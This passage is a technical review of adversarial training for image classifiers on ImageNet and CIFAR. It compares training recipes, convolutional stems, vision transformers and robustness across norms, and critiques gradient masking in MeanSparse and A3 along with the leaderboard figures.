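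The light recipe also works for ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. ConvNeXt-T failed to train with the usual settings but reached 44.44% with the light recipe, 2.7 points more than XCiT-S12. DeiT-S, a plain ViT, improved from 32.70% to 37.90%.

Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the light recipe helps because it makes the one-step attack more effective. They compared the loss after one attack step with the loss after 200. The two were close throughout training with the light recipe, but the one-step loss was much lower with the usual settings. The light recipe therefore trained the network on stronger adversarial examples. The measurement doesn't explain why heavy augmentation weakens the attack.

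One attack step during training can still be too few. XCiT-L12, which has 104 million parameters, had 43.78% robust accuracy after one-step training and 47.60% after two-step training. Evaluating with PGD-10 would have hidden this problem, because the one-step XCiT-L12 beat the smaller XCiT-M12 under that attack. The final XCiT-M12 has 45.24% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Training on a 64-core TPUv4 system took 19.5 hours for XCiT-S12 and 39 hours for XCiT-L12.

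### Starting from a pre-trained network

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, reached the opposite conclusion about augmentation. They started adversarial training from an ordinary ImageNet classifier instead of random weights. This classifier has no robustness, but it already separates the classes, and it requires no extra images because it learned from the same training set. Heavy augmentation then worked from the first epoch, whereas it made ConvNeXt training fail when they started from random weights.

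They tested each change on ConvNeXt-T and on ViT-S, two networks that need about the same computation per image. The training attack was two-step Auto-PGD. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with and without a convolutional stem, a different set of first layers:

| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T + stem | ViT-S | ViT-S + stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, cropping only, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
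| + pre-trained start | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| + heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

The training changes add between 11.5 and 13.7 points, depending on the network. In the last row, the stem adds 0.9 points to ConvNeXt-T and 4.1 to ViT-S, leaving them only 1.4 points apart. The training recipe evidently matters much more than the architecture here, although the first row uses a deliberately basic recipe, not the best one previously available.

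The ConvNeXt-T trained with the light recipe is a fairer starting point, at 44.4%. The new recipe gives 48.6% on the same network. Adding the stem raises this to 49.5%, and a third attack step to 50.2%. The recipe thus accounts for about three quarters of the 5.8-point gain.

Some of that gain comes from extra computation. The light recipe used 220 passes per training image, the two-step runs of 300 epochs used 900, and the three-step run used 1,200. But a 50-epoch run with only 150 passes reached 46.5% without the stem. These counts leave out the ordinary training that produced the starting weights. Those weights can be downloaded for standard networks, but the small networks with a new stem needed another 100 epochs of ordinary training first.

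The two views of augmentation can be reconciled. Heavy augmentation makes the task harder, so it helps only if the network has a good initialization or trains for long enough. ViT-S gained nothing from it in 50 epochs. The table has no 300-epoch run with light augmentation, so it doesn't show how much of the last gain required heavy augmentation.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, provide evidence that pre-training is not essential. They trained Swin transformers, which limit attention to local windows and shrink the image in stages. Mixup alone added 5.2 points for a Swin-S trained from random weights. For the larger Swin-B, pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a much larger labelled dataset, sped up training but changed final robust accuracy only from 57.3% to 57.4%.

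The best weight decay also depends on the rest of the recipe. Raising it to 0.5 had added three points to XCiT-S12, but Liu and colleagues found that any weight decay lowered the robustness of Swin-S, and Singh and colleagues found that varying it around their value of 0.05 had no effect. Heavy augmentation may already provide the benefit that the light recipe gets from weight decay.

### The convolutional stem

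The first layer of ViT-S, the patch stem, turns each patch of 16 × 16 pixels into a token in one step. Singh and colleagues replaced it with four small convolutional layers that each halve the height and width, from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and 14. This produces the same 14 × 14 grid of tokens, but each token already contains information from neighbouring patches. ConvNeXt starts with patches of 4 × 4, so its new stem needs only two such layers. The change increases computation by about 8% for ViT-S and 3% for ConvNeXt-T.

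Without the new stem, ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy is 4.6 points higher than ViT-S's 44.0%. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which has the layout of a ViT but uses convolutions instead of attention, reaches 44.2%. ConvNeXt-T's lead therefore seems to come from shrinking the image gradually, not from using convolutions, although it also has 28.6 million parameters, against about 22 million for the other two. The stem's larger benefit for ViT-S fits this explanation, since ViT-S otherwise has no gradual shrinking.

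### Attacks in other norms

All these networks were trained only against l_∞ perturbations. Singh and colleagues also attacked them in an l_2 ball of radius 2 and an l_1 ball of radius 75, where the l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. An l_2 attacker can concentrate its budget on four values and switch each from 0 to 1, and an l_1 attacker can do the same to 75 values, while the l_∞ attacker can't change any value by more than 0.016. Robustness in the l_∞ ball therefore doesn't guarantee robustness in the other two.

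| Network | Epochs | Clean | l_∞ | l_2 | l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T + stem | 300 | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S | 300 | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S + stem | 300 | 72.6% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 50 | 75.6% | 54.3% | 48.5% | 23.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B + stem | 50 | 75.3% | 54.4% | 50.1% | 24.8% |
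| ViT-B | 50 | 73.3% | 50.0% | 52.1% | 33.1% |
| ViT-B + stem | 50 | 74.4% | 52.6% | 54.4% | 31.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B + stem | 250 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B + stem | 250 | 76.3% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

On the small networks, the convolutional stem adds around ten points or more in both of the other norms, l_2 and l_1. The advantage is much weaker on the larger networks, which have about 87 million parameters, although Singh and colleagues present it as general. The stem adds only one or two points to ConvNeXt-B and lowers the l_1 result of ViT-B. InternImage-T, which already has a convolutional stem, lost only 1.3 points in l_2 and 1.4 in l_1 when they replaced that stem with a patch stem. They do not establish why the convolutional stem helps against these attacks.

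The choice between ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B depends on the norm of the attack. After 250 epochs, ConvNeXt-B has 1.5 points higher robust accuracy in l_∞, but ViT-B is 7.2 points higher in l_2 and 8.7 in l_1, and its clean accuracy is slightly higher. ViT-B is probably the better choice when the norm can't be predicted.

Changes that improve robustness in the training norm can also reduce it in the other norms. Increasing training from 50 to 250 epochs raised the l_∞ robustness of ConvNeXt-B with the stem by 1.8 points but lowered its robustness in each of the other norms by about one point. On ConvNeXt-T without the stem, heavy augmentation raised l_∞ robustness by 4.9 points and lowered l_2 robustness by 4.3.

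### Transformers on CIFAR-10

Transformers do poorly on CIFAR-10 when trained only on its 50,000 images. Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12 on it from scratch and got 82.84% clean and 39.49% robust accuracy at the usual radius of 8/255. Adding generated images raised robust accuracy to 47.88%. Adversarial pre-training on ImageNet, followed by only 20 epochs of TRADES on CIFAR-10, gave 90.06% clean and 56.14% robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their ConvNeXt-B in a similar way and reached 93.55% clean and 58.17% robust accuracy.

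In their 2025 paper on CIFAR transformers, Wu and colleagues instead used far more generated images. They took the 50 million EDM images and most of the recipe that had given a WRN-70-16 70.69% robust accuracy, and trained plain vision transformers with patches of 2 × 2 pixels. Their main changes were:

- They replaced stochastic gradient descent with Lion, another optimiser. With the old one, ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% clean accuracy.
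- They lowered the TRADES weight β from 5 to 3 on CIFAR-10.
- They raised label smoothing to 0.4, although values from 0.1 to 0.4 made hardly any difference.

| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
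| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.94% |

(The text of the paper gives the last result as 74.97%.)

When trained equally long, ViT-L/2 is 1.5 points ahead of the WRN-70-16 in both clean and robust accuracy. Training it five times as long adds 2.8 points of robust accuracy, so about two thirds of the total gain comes from longer training. The Lion optimiser raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 only from 67.31% to 67.42%, so it doesn't explain the lead over Wide ResNets. The strongest evidence for the architecture is ViT-B/2, which slightly outperforms the WRN-70-16 with a third of the parameters and 44% less computation per image.

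The robustness depends heavily on the generated images. In shorter runs of ViT-B/2, accuracy under PGD-40 rose from 56.9% with only real images to 73.8% when 90% of the images were generated. On CIFAR-100, transformers also seem to lose less clean accuracy when trained for robustness. ViT-L/2 reached 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy after 6,000 epochs, compared with 75.22% and 42.67% for the WRN-70-16.

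On a TPU v4-256 system, ViT-B/2 trained at 10.34 updates per second and ViT-L/2 at 3.18, with 1,024 images per update. At 50,000 images per epoch, training takes about 2.6 hours for 2,000 epochs of ViT-B/2 and about 43 hours for 10,000 epochs of ViT-L/2.

### The best ImageNet results

Without additional training images, Singh and colleagues' best result is 57.3% robust accuracy and 76.9% clean accuracy. They trained ConvNeXt-B with the stem at 224 × 224 pixels and tested it at 256 × 256. The larger images give the attacker 31% more values to change, but they also make objects easier to classify, and at this radius the second effect is larger.

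Liu and colleagues reached higher robust accuracy with a larger network, Swin-L, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. They report 62.3% on 1,000 random validation images, but the network gets 59.56% on RobustBench's 5,000 images, which shows that small test samples can be misleading. Researchers still use Swin-L and the similar ConvNeXt-L, for example in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

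The highest ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack appears to be 71.0% as of December 2026. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, obtained it with a plain vision transformer of one billion parameters and DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion web images with captions instead of class labels. A fixed text encoder turns each caption into a vector, and the image network learns to match each attacked image to its caption's vector.

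AdvXL makes such a run feasible by doing most of the training on 112 × 112 pixel images with a one-step attack. A much shorter final stage uses full-size images and a three-step attack. On a smaller ViT trained only on ImageNet, starting with small images cut computation by 75% and lowered accuracy under PGD-20 from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the final stage, accuracy was 39.3%.

The billion-parameter network also beat the previous best results of l_∞-trained networks by 14.2 points for l_2 and 12.9 points for l_1. The network and the dataset grew together, so the main result doesn't show how much each contributed.

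RobustBench's ImageNet list does not include this result. According to *VanillaBench*, the list's top entry in July 2026 had 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. It adds MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations in a network's features, to the already trained Swin-L. The robust accuracy is doubtful because, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists lower robust accuracy for MeanSparse under an adapted attack than for the network without it. On CIFAR-100, the adapted attack reduced MeanSparse's robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%.

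### Weight averaging, TRADES and generated images

Weight averaging added 1.4 points in the controlled study on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues measured a gain of 0.2 points, or two of their 1,000 test images, and Singh and colleagues saw little to no effect. One possible reason is that averaging delays a decline late in training, and this decline was smaller on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 300 epochs without overfitting.

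These studies don't show whether TRADES helps on ImageNet, because they all train with the standard adversarial loss or, for captions, a matching loss. One reason may be that TRADES also has to process the original image in every update, which adds about 9% to the computation with ten attack steps but a third with two. TRADES works well with transformers on CIFAR-10, but Wu and colleagues didn't compare it with standard training there.

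The evidence for generated images is also limited. Gowal's group gained less than a point from 5 million of them, but that experiment predates EDM and used smaller networks than today's best. It is therefore weak evidence of how much hundreds of millions of better images could add.

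## The reported gains compared on common tests

Between 2017 and 2024, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list rose from 44.04% to 73.71%. The table lists the main steps, all at an l_∞ radius of about 8/255. The "first reported" column gives the result from each original publication and the attack used to measure it.

| Method | What changed | Network | Added images | First reported | AutoAttack |
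|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (2017) | trains on attacked images | WRN-34-10 | none | 45.8% (PGD-20) | 44.04% |
| TRADES (2019) | penalty for unstable predictions | WRN-34-10 | none | 56.61% (PGD-20) | 53.08% |
| Adversarial pre-training (2019) | starts from a robust ImageNet network | WRN-28-10 | ImageNet | 57.4% (PGD-20) | 54.92% |
| Robust self-training (2019) | pseudo-labelled images | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 real | 62.5% (tuned PGD) | 59.53% |
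| UAT++ (2019) | pseudo-labelled images | depth 106 | 200,000 real | 56.30% (MultiTargeted) | 56.03% |
| MART (2020) | more weight on hard images | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 real | 65.04% (PGD-20) | 56.29% |
| GAIRAT (2020) | more weight on hard images | WRN-32-10 | none | 57.81% (PGD-20) | – |
| Early stopping (2020) | standard training, stopped at its peak | WRN-34-20 | none | 56.8% (PGD, WRN-28-10) | 53.42% |
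| AWP with TRADES (2020) | attack on the weights | WRN-34-10 | none | 56.17% (AutoAttack) | 56.17% |
| Combined recipe (2020) | weight averaging, SiLU, larger network | WRN-70-16 | none | 57.20% (AutoAttack) | 57.20% |
| Combined recipe (2020) | the same, with extra data | WRN-70-16 | real | 65.88% (AutoAttack) | 65.88% |
| DDPM and CutMix (2021) | generated images | WRN-70-16 | 1 million generated | 64.25% (AutoAttack) | 64.25% |
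| EDM (2023) | better generated images, longer training | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 70.69% (AutoAttack) | 70.69% |
| Scaling (2024) | larger network, more images | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71% (AutoAttack) | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | operator added after training | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 75.28% (AutoAttack) | 75.28%, but 73.10% under an adaptive attack |
| Vision transformer (2025) | different architecture | ViT-L/2 | 50 million generated | 74.97% (AutoAttack) | not on the leaderboard |

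GAIRAT has no AutoAttack figure here because its leaderboard entry uses a different loss and extra images. The original version had 44% accuracy under an attack that rescales the logits. RobustBench lists the UAT++ network as a WRN-28-10, but its clean accuracy of 86.46% matches that of the depth-106 network in the original paper, so the label is probably wrong.

### Stronger attacks and fairer baselines

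Replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowers the measured robust accuracy of TRADES, adversarial pre-training and robust self-training by about three points each and leaves their order unchanged. MART drops by almost nine points. UAT++ drops by only 0.3, because its reported accuracy already came from a strong attack.

Since 2020, most groups have run AutoAttack themselves, and later evaluations have changed their numbers little. The lowest known accuracy on RobustBench is within 0.13 points of the AutoAttack result for the networks that the DeepMind group and Wang and colleagues trained on extra real or generated images. On CIFAR-100, a newer attack called MALT lowered the accuracy of Wang's two networks by only 0.01 and 0.06 points.

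AutoAttack corrects for a weak attack, but it can't correct for a weak baseline. The next table therefore adds a column for experiments in which one group trained both networks. All gains are in points:

| Change | As first reported | Released networks, AutoAttack | Controlled comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES instead of standard training | 9.6 | 9.0 | 1.1 |
| 500,000 unlabelled images added to TRADES | 7.1 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
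| MART instead of TRADES, with those images | 1.9 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| AWP | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

The controlled results come from Gowal's study, except for AWP, where the comparison uses standard training on a small network.

TRADES keeps nearly all of its nine-point lead under AutoAttack, but most of the lead disappears in the controlled comparison, where both methods use early stopping. The TRADES loss function accounts for about one of the nine points.

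MART's gain doesn't hold up on either test, but the gain from unlabelled images holds up on both. Carmon and colleagues had compared their network with one trained on the same loss, so the unlabelled images were already the main difference between the two.

### One network from 2019 to 2023

The rise from 44% to 74% also includes the effect of much larger networks. Several groups have used the WRN-28-10, so its results show what changed at a fixed size:

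| Year | Added images | Other changes | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 500,000 real | robust self-training | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | real, new selection | weight averaging, SiLU, larger share of unlabelled images | 89.48% | 62.80% |
| 2023 | 20 million generated | 2,400 epochs, larger batches | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 2023 | 20 million generated | modified KL loss | 92.16% | 67.73% |

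The 3.3-point gain in 2020 comes from better components of the training setup, although the new selection of real images accounts for perhaps 0.7 points.

Most of the next 4.5 points depend on longer training, not just on replacing real images with generated ones. In runs of 800 epochs, training with a million generated images gave only 0.9 points more than training with Carmon's real ones. Using 20 million generated images and three times as many epochs added another 3.4.

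The longer training depends on the generated images, because without a large supply of new images the network overfits long before 2,400 epochs. Together, the two changes add about 13 points over Wang's best run without added images at this network size, far more than any change of loss adds in the controlled comparisons.

### How far CIFAR-10 alone goes

The best RobustBench entry trained without extra or generated images, a WRN-34-20 from *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* (2024), has 58.09% robust accuracy. That is five points more than TRADES had in 2019, but the 2024 network is wider.

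The wider network makes little difference here, because a WRN-34-10 from *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) already reached 58.04%. So new losses, attack schedules and augmentations added about five points in three years at equal network size, and the list gained almost nothing in the next two years. Two much larger WRN-70-16s trained without added images score 57.61% and 57.20%, slightly less than this WRN-34-10.

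The leaderboard understates the best result by about two points, though, because it omits the WRN-70-16 that Rebuffi and colleagues trained to 60.07% with CutMix and weight averaging. Their WRN-28-10 reached only 57.50%, so a larger network does help once something prevents overfitting.

The same architecture trained with 50 million generated images scores more than ten points above even the 60.07% result. Smaller networks also score higher with extra real images. The best WRN-34-10 with extra data reaches 62.83%, almost five points more than the best one without.

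### MeanSparse and the missing gradient

The highest AutoAttack result on the CIFAR-10 list involved no new training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took networks that other groups had trained adversarially, froze the weights, and inserted an operator before the activation functions. One pass over the training set gives the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each channel. The operator then replaces values close to the mean with the mean itself:

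```
output = μ        if |input − μ| ≤ α·σ
output = input    otherwise
```

If a channel has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and α is 0.25, inputs between 0.5 and 1.5 all become 1, while an input of 1.6 is unchanged. The rationale is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. With α around 0.2, clean accuracy barely changes. The pass over CIFAR-10 takes less than two minutes for a WRN-70-16.

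On the WRN-94-16, the operator raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. However, it masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, the output is constant for inputs between 0.5 and 1.5, so its derivative there is zero. If the input is 1.3, the gradient gives PGD no indication that increasing it to 1.6 would change the output.

They ran two tests to show that the gain was more than masking, both on a ResNet-18 with α = 0.2:

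- Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, the operator raised accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%.
- They designed an adaptive version of 50-step PGD, with a penalty for changing the values that the operator blocks. It was meant to find perturbations that the operator would let through. Accuracy was still 53.56%, compared with 51.56% without the operator.

Neither test rules out gradient masking. Square Attack leaves the unmodified ResNet-18 with eight points more accuracy than Auto-PGD does, so it is too weak to detect masking that raises measured accuracy by only one or two points. The adaptive attack steered the search away from the blocked values but did not restore the missing gradient.

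A standard technique does restore it. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in their 2018 paper on masked gradients, runs the real network forwards but swaps the troublesome operation for a smooth substitute when computing gradients. For MeanSparse, an obvious substitute is to pretend that the operator passes every value through unchanged. RobustBench gives results for Auto-PGD with BPDA on three networks:

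| Network | Dataset | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

(RaWideResNet is the redesigned network of Peng and colleagues.)

In all three cases, the reported gain disappears, and the modified network has lower robust accuracy than the network it started from. This doesn't prove that the operator does harm, because every number in the table is an upper bound and a new attack might also lower the accuracy of the unmodified networks.

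RobustBench's automatic warning flagged neither CIFAR-10 entry, but it relies on Square Attack, so it works poorly when masking hides only a few points. Amini and colleagues also report a gain from 84.97% to 87.28% for l_2 balls on CIFAR-10. This gain rests on ordinary AutoAttack and deserves the same doubt.

### A3 and other plug-in modules

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes A3, a small module that usually sits after the network's last block. A learned mask divides the channels into two groups, and the module scales each group down by a factor that depends on how strongly the masked channels respond. During training, a second copy scales the same channels up, and extra loss terms train the network to classify better with the scaled-down channels than with the scaled-up ones. Only the scaled-down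 version runs at test time.

The results for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 include a useful control, in which the network trained with A3 runs with the module switched off:

| Attack | Without A3 | With A3 | Trained with A3, module off |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 49.12% | 58.66% | 51.56% |
| C&W | 48.19% | 52.33% | 51.62% |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 47.28% | 46.72% |

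The gain shrinks from 9.5 points under PGD-20 to 3.0 under AutoAttack. Switching the module off reduces the gain by 7.1 points under PGD-20 but only 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the gain under AutoAttack therefore comes from the changed training, and the module's main effect at test time is to make PGD less successful.

The network's lower confidence with A3 suggests that PGD fails for the same reason as with MART and GAIRAT, whose networks spread their probability over many classes. With A3, average confidence falls from 84% to 71% on correctly classified clean images and from 80% to 61% under PGD-20.

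Gonçalves and colleagues checked for gradient masking by confirming that accuracy falls with more attack steps and with a larger radius, and that Square Attack is weaker than the gradient attacks. These three checks can reveal severe masking, but MeanSparse passes at least two of them. On the ResNet-18 with α = 0.2, its accuracy falls from 50.37% to 13.41% when the radius doubles to 16/255, and Square Attack is about ten points weaker than Auto-PGD.

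Gonçalves and colleagues ran no attack designed for the module, so A3 has had an easier test than MeanSparse, whose own adaptive attack was not strong enough. A simple first test would be to craft adversarial examples with the module off and then try them with it on. The mask formula also contains random noise. If that noise stays on at test time, an attack should average its gradients over many draws.

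The baseline is a separate problem. Pang, Lin and colleagues reached 48.39% accuracy under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18 using only standard adversarial training, compared with 47.28% for A3. On the WRN-34-10, A3's best result is 51.69%, below the original TRADES network's 53.08%. A3 might still improve a well-tuned network, but the experiments don't test that.

The same paper compares seven earlier plug-ins using their official code. With standard training on the ResNet-18, two plug-ins, CAS and CIFS, raised PGD-20 accuracy by 0.9 and 2.2 points but lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.9 and 0.6 points. They also lowered AutoAttack accuracy in the other five CIFAR-10 combinations of network and training method. The remaining five plug-ins added 1.1 to 1.9 points under AutoAttack on the ResNet-18, less than the four-point difference between the two baselines.

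### The cost in clean accuracy

Robustness papers usually compare a network's clean accuracy with that of earlier robust networks, which doesn't show how much clean accuracy is lost through adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) compares the networks on RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. For the CIFAR-10 l_∞ list, it pairs 96 of the 98 entries with an ordinary network of matching architecture. On average, the robust networks have 7.6 points less clean accuracy.

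Of the 184 matched networks across all the lists, 94 are matched only approximately, using a related architecture as a proxy because nobody has published the ordinary accuracy of their own. For example, the proxy for the WRN-70-16 is a WRN-40-8 with 95.34% accuracy. That is probably too low, because the reference for the WRN-28-10, also a much smaller network than the WRN-70-16, is 96.00%. Measured against the proxy, Wang's WRN-70-16 loses 2.1 points of accuracy, but the true loss is more likely to be around three. Proxies have little effect on the average gap, which is 7.9 points for the 41 CIFAR-10 networks with exact matches.

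An average over seven years does not describe current methods well. Relative to a clean accuracy of 96.00%, the WRN-28-10 lost 6.3 points in 2019, 6.5 in 2020 and 3.6 in 2023. Generated images and longer training nearly halved this loss while also adding robustness. Each loss would be 1.2 points smaller if measured against the ordinary WRN-28-10 on RobustBench, which has a clean accuracy of only 94.78%.

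Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy in more uniform comparisons. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 networks on seven datasets and found the same drop, along with a larger gap between training and test performance. But the networks became more robust to both random perturbations and attacks.

Combining two networks can recover much of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. MixedNUTS blends the outputs of a robust WRN-70-16 and an ordinary ResNet-152. On CIFAR-10 it has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy under an adaptive attack, which is about two points more clean accuracy and one point less robust accuracy than the best WRN-70-16s alone. The trade-off is far better on CIFAR-100, where MixedNUTS has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy on RobustBench, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for Wang's WRN-70-16. However, the ensembles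 are marked as using extra data, and they need a second large network at test time.

*VanillaBench* also ranks the networks by AutoAttack accuracy alone, so MeanSparse comes first with 75.28%. RobustBench's list had already placed it second in April 2026, based on the 73.10% figure. The mistake hardly affects the estimates of lost clean accuracy, because MeanSparse and the network it modifies differ by less than 0.1 points on that measure.

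### CIFAR-100 and l_2 balls

The cost depends heavily on the test. These are the averages from *VanillaBench*, with the number of exact matches in brackets:

| Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean points lost, all matches | Clean points lost, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_∞ | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.6 | 7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.5 | 4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, l_∞ | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.5 | 14.0 (10) |

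The 17.5-point loss for CIFAR-100 is too high. The paper puts the MeanSparse WRN-70-16, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its ordinary match. That implies the match has 95.34% accuracy, which is the WRN-40-8's result on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WRN-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The exact matches avoid this error, so 14.0 points is the better estimate. The best exactly matched network, Cui's WRN-28-10 with 73.85%, loses 6.9 points.

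Comparison with proxies also explains why some robust l_2 networks seem to lose no clean accuracy. Wang's WRN-70-16 for l_2 balls has 95.54% clean accuracy, slightly higher than the proxy's 95.34% but lower than an ordinary WRN-28-10's.

The benefit of added images carries over to all three tests. These are the AutoAttack results of WRN-70-16s from Gowal's combined recipe, without and with real extra images, and from Wang's recipe with generated ones:

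| Test | No added images | Real images | Generated images | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_∞ | 57.20% | 65.88% | 70.69% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 | 74.50% | 80.53% | 84.97% | 41% |
| CIFAR-100, l_∞ | 30.03% | 36.88% | 42.67% | 18% |

The last column compares the first and third results. The total gains are similar, between 10 and 14 points, but they represent different shares of the errors under attack. For l_2 balls on CIFAR-10, the new recipe and images removed two fifths of these errors. On CIFAR-100, they removed less than a fifth, and the best network still fails on more than half of the attacked images.

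Without added images, the choice of loss seems to matter more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-100 entry of this kind on RobustBench is Cui's WRN-34-10 with 32.52%, 2.5 points above Gowal's much larger WRN-70-16. AutoAugment contributed 0.6 points to that result. On CIFAR-10, Cui's WRN-34-10 and Gowal's WRN-70-16 score almost the same, at 57.09% and 57.20%.

### Attacks in another norm

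All these results use the same norm for training and testing, but an attacker need not keep to that norm. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, an l_2 attacker can change 256 of an image's 3,072 values by 8/255 each and stay inside the l_∞ ball. The same l_2 budget also allows a change of 128/255 to a single value, which is sixteen times the l_∞ limit. Training against l_∞ perturbations therefore covers only part of the l_2 ball.

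Amini and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 with standard l_∞ training before adding their operator. Its robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 49.12% in the l_∞ ball and 59.98% in the l_2 ball. The l_2 figure is higher only because the l_2 test is easier. A PreAct ResNet-18 that Wu, Xia and Wang trained against l_2 perturbations had 69.15% robust accuracy under PGD-20. Training against l_∞ instead of l_2 perturbations thus lowers l_2 robust accuracy by roughly nine points, or slightly less, since PGD-20 is a weaker attack than Auto-PGD.

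The loss is probably larger in the other direction. An l_∞ attack that shifts every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation whose l_2 norm is 3.5 times the largest used in l_2 training.

A broader comparison, Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026), is not reliable enough to use. It attacks ten networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in several norms and reports that each network's worst result is on average 23.5 points below its l_∞ accuracy. However, three of the ten l_∞ accuracies belong to other networks. For example, the table lists Pang's WRN-70-16 at 71.07%, which is the result of Peng's network, while RobustBench lists Pang's at 63.35%. The abstract also gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the text gives that gap as 11.2 points. The qualitative finding that l_∞-trained networks are weakest against l_1 attacks is more believable, because Singh and colleagues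 found the same on ImageNet.
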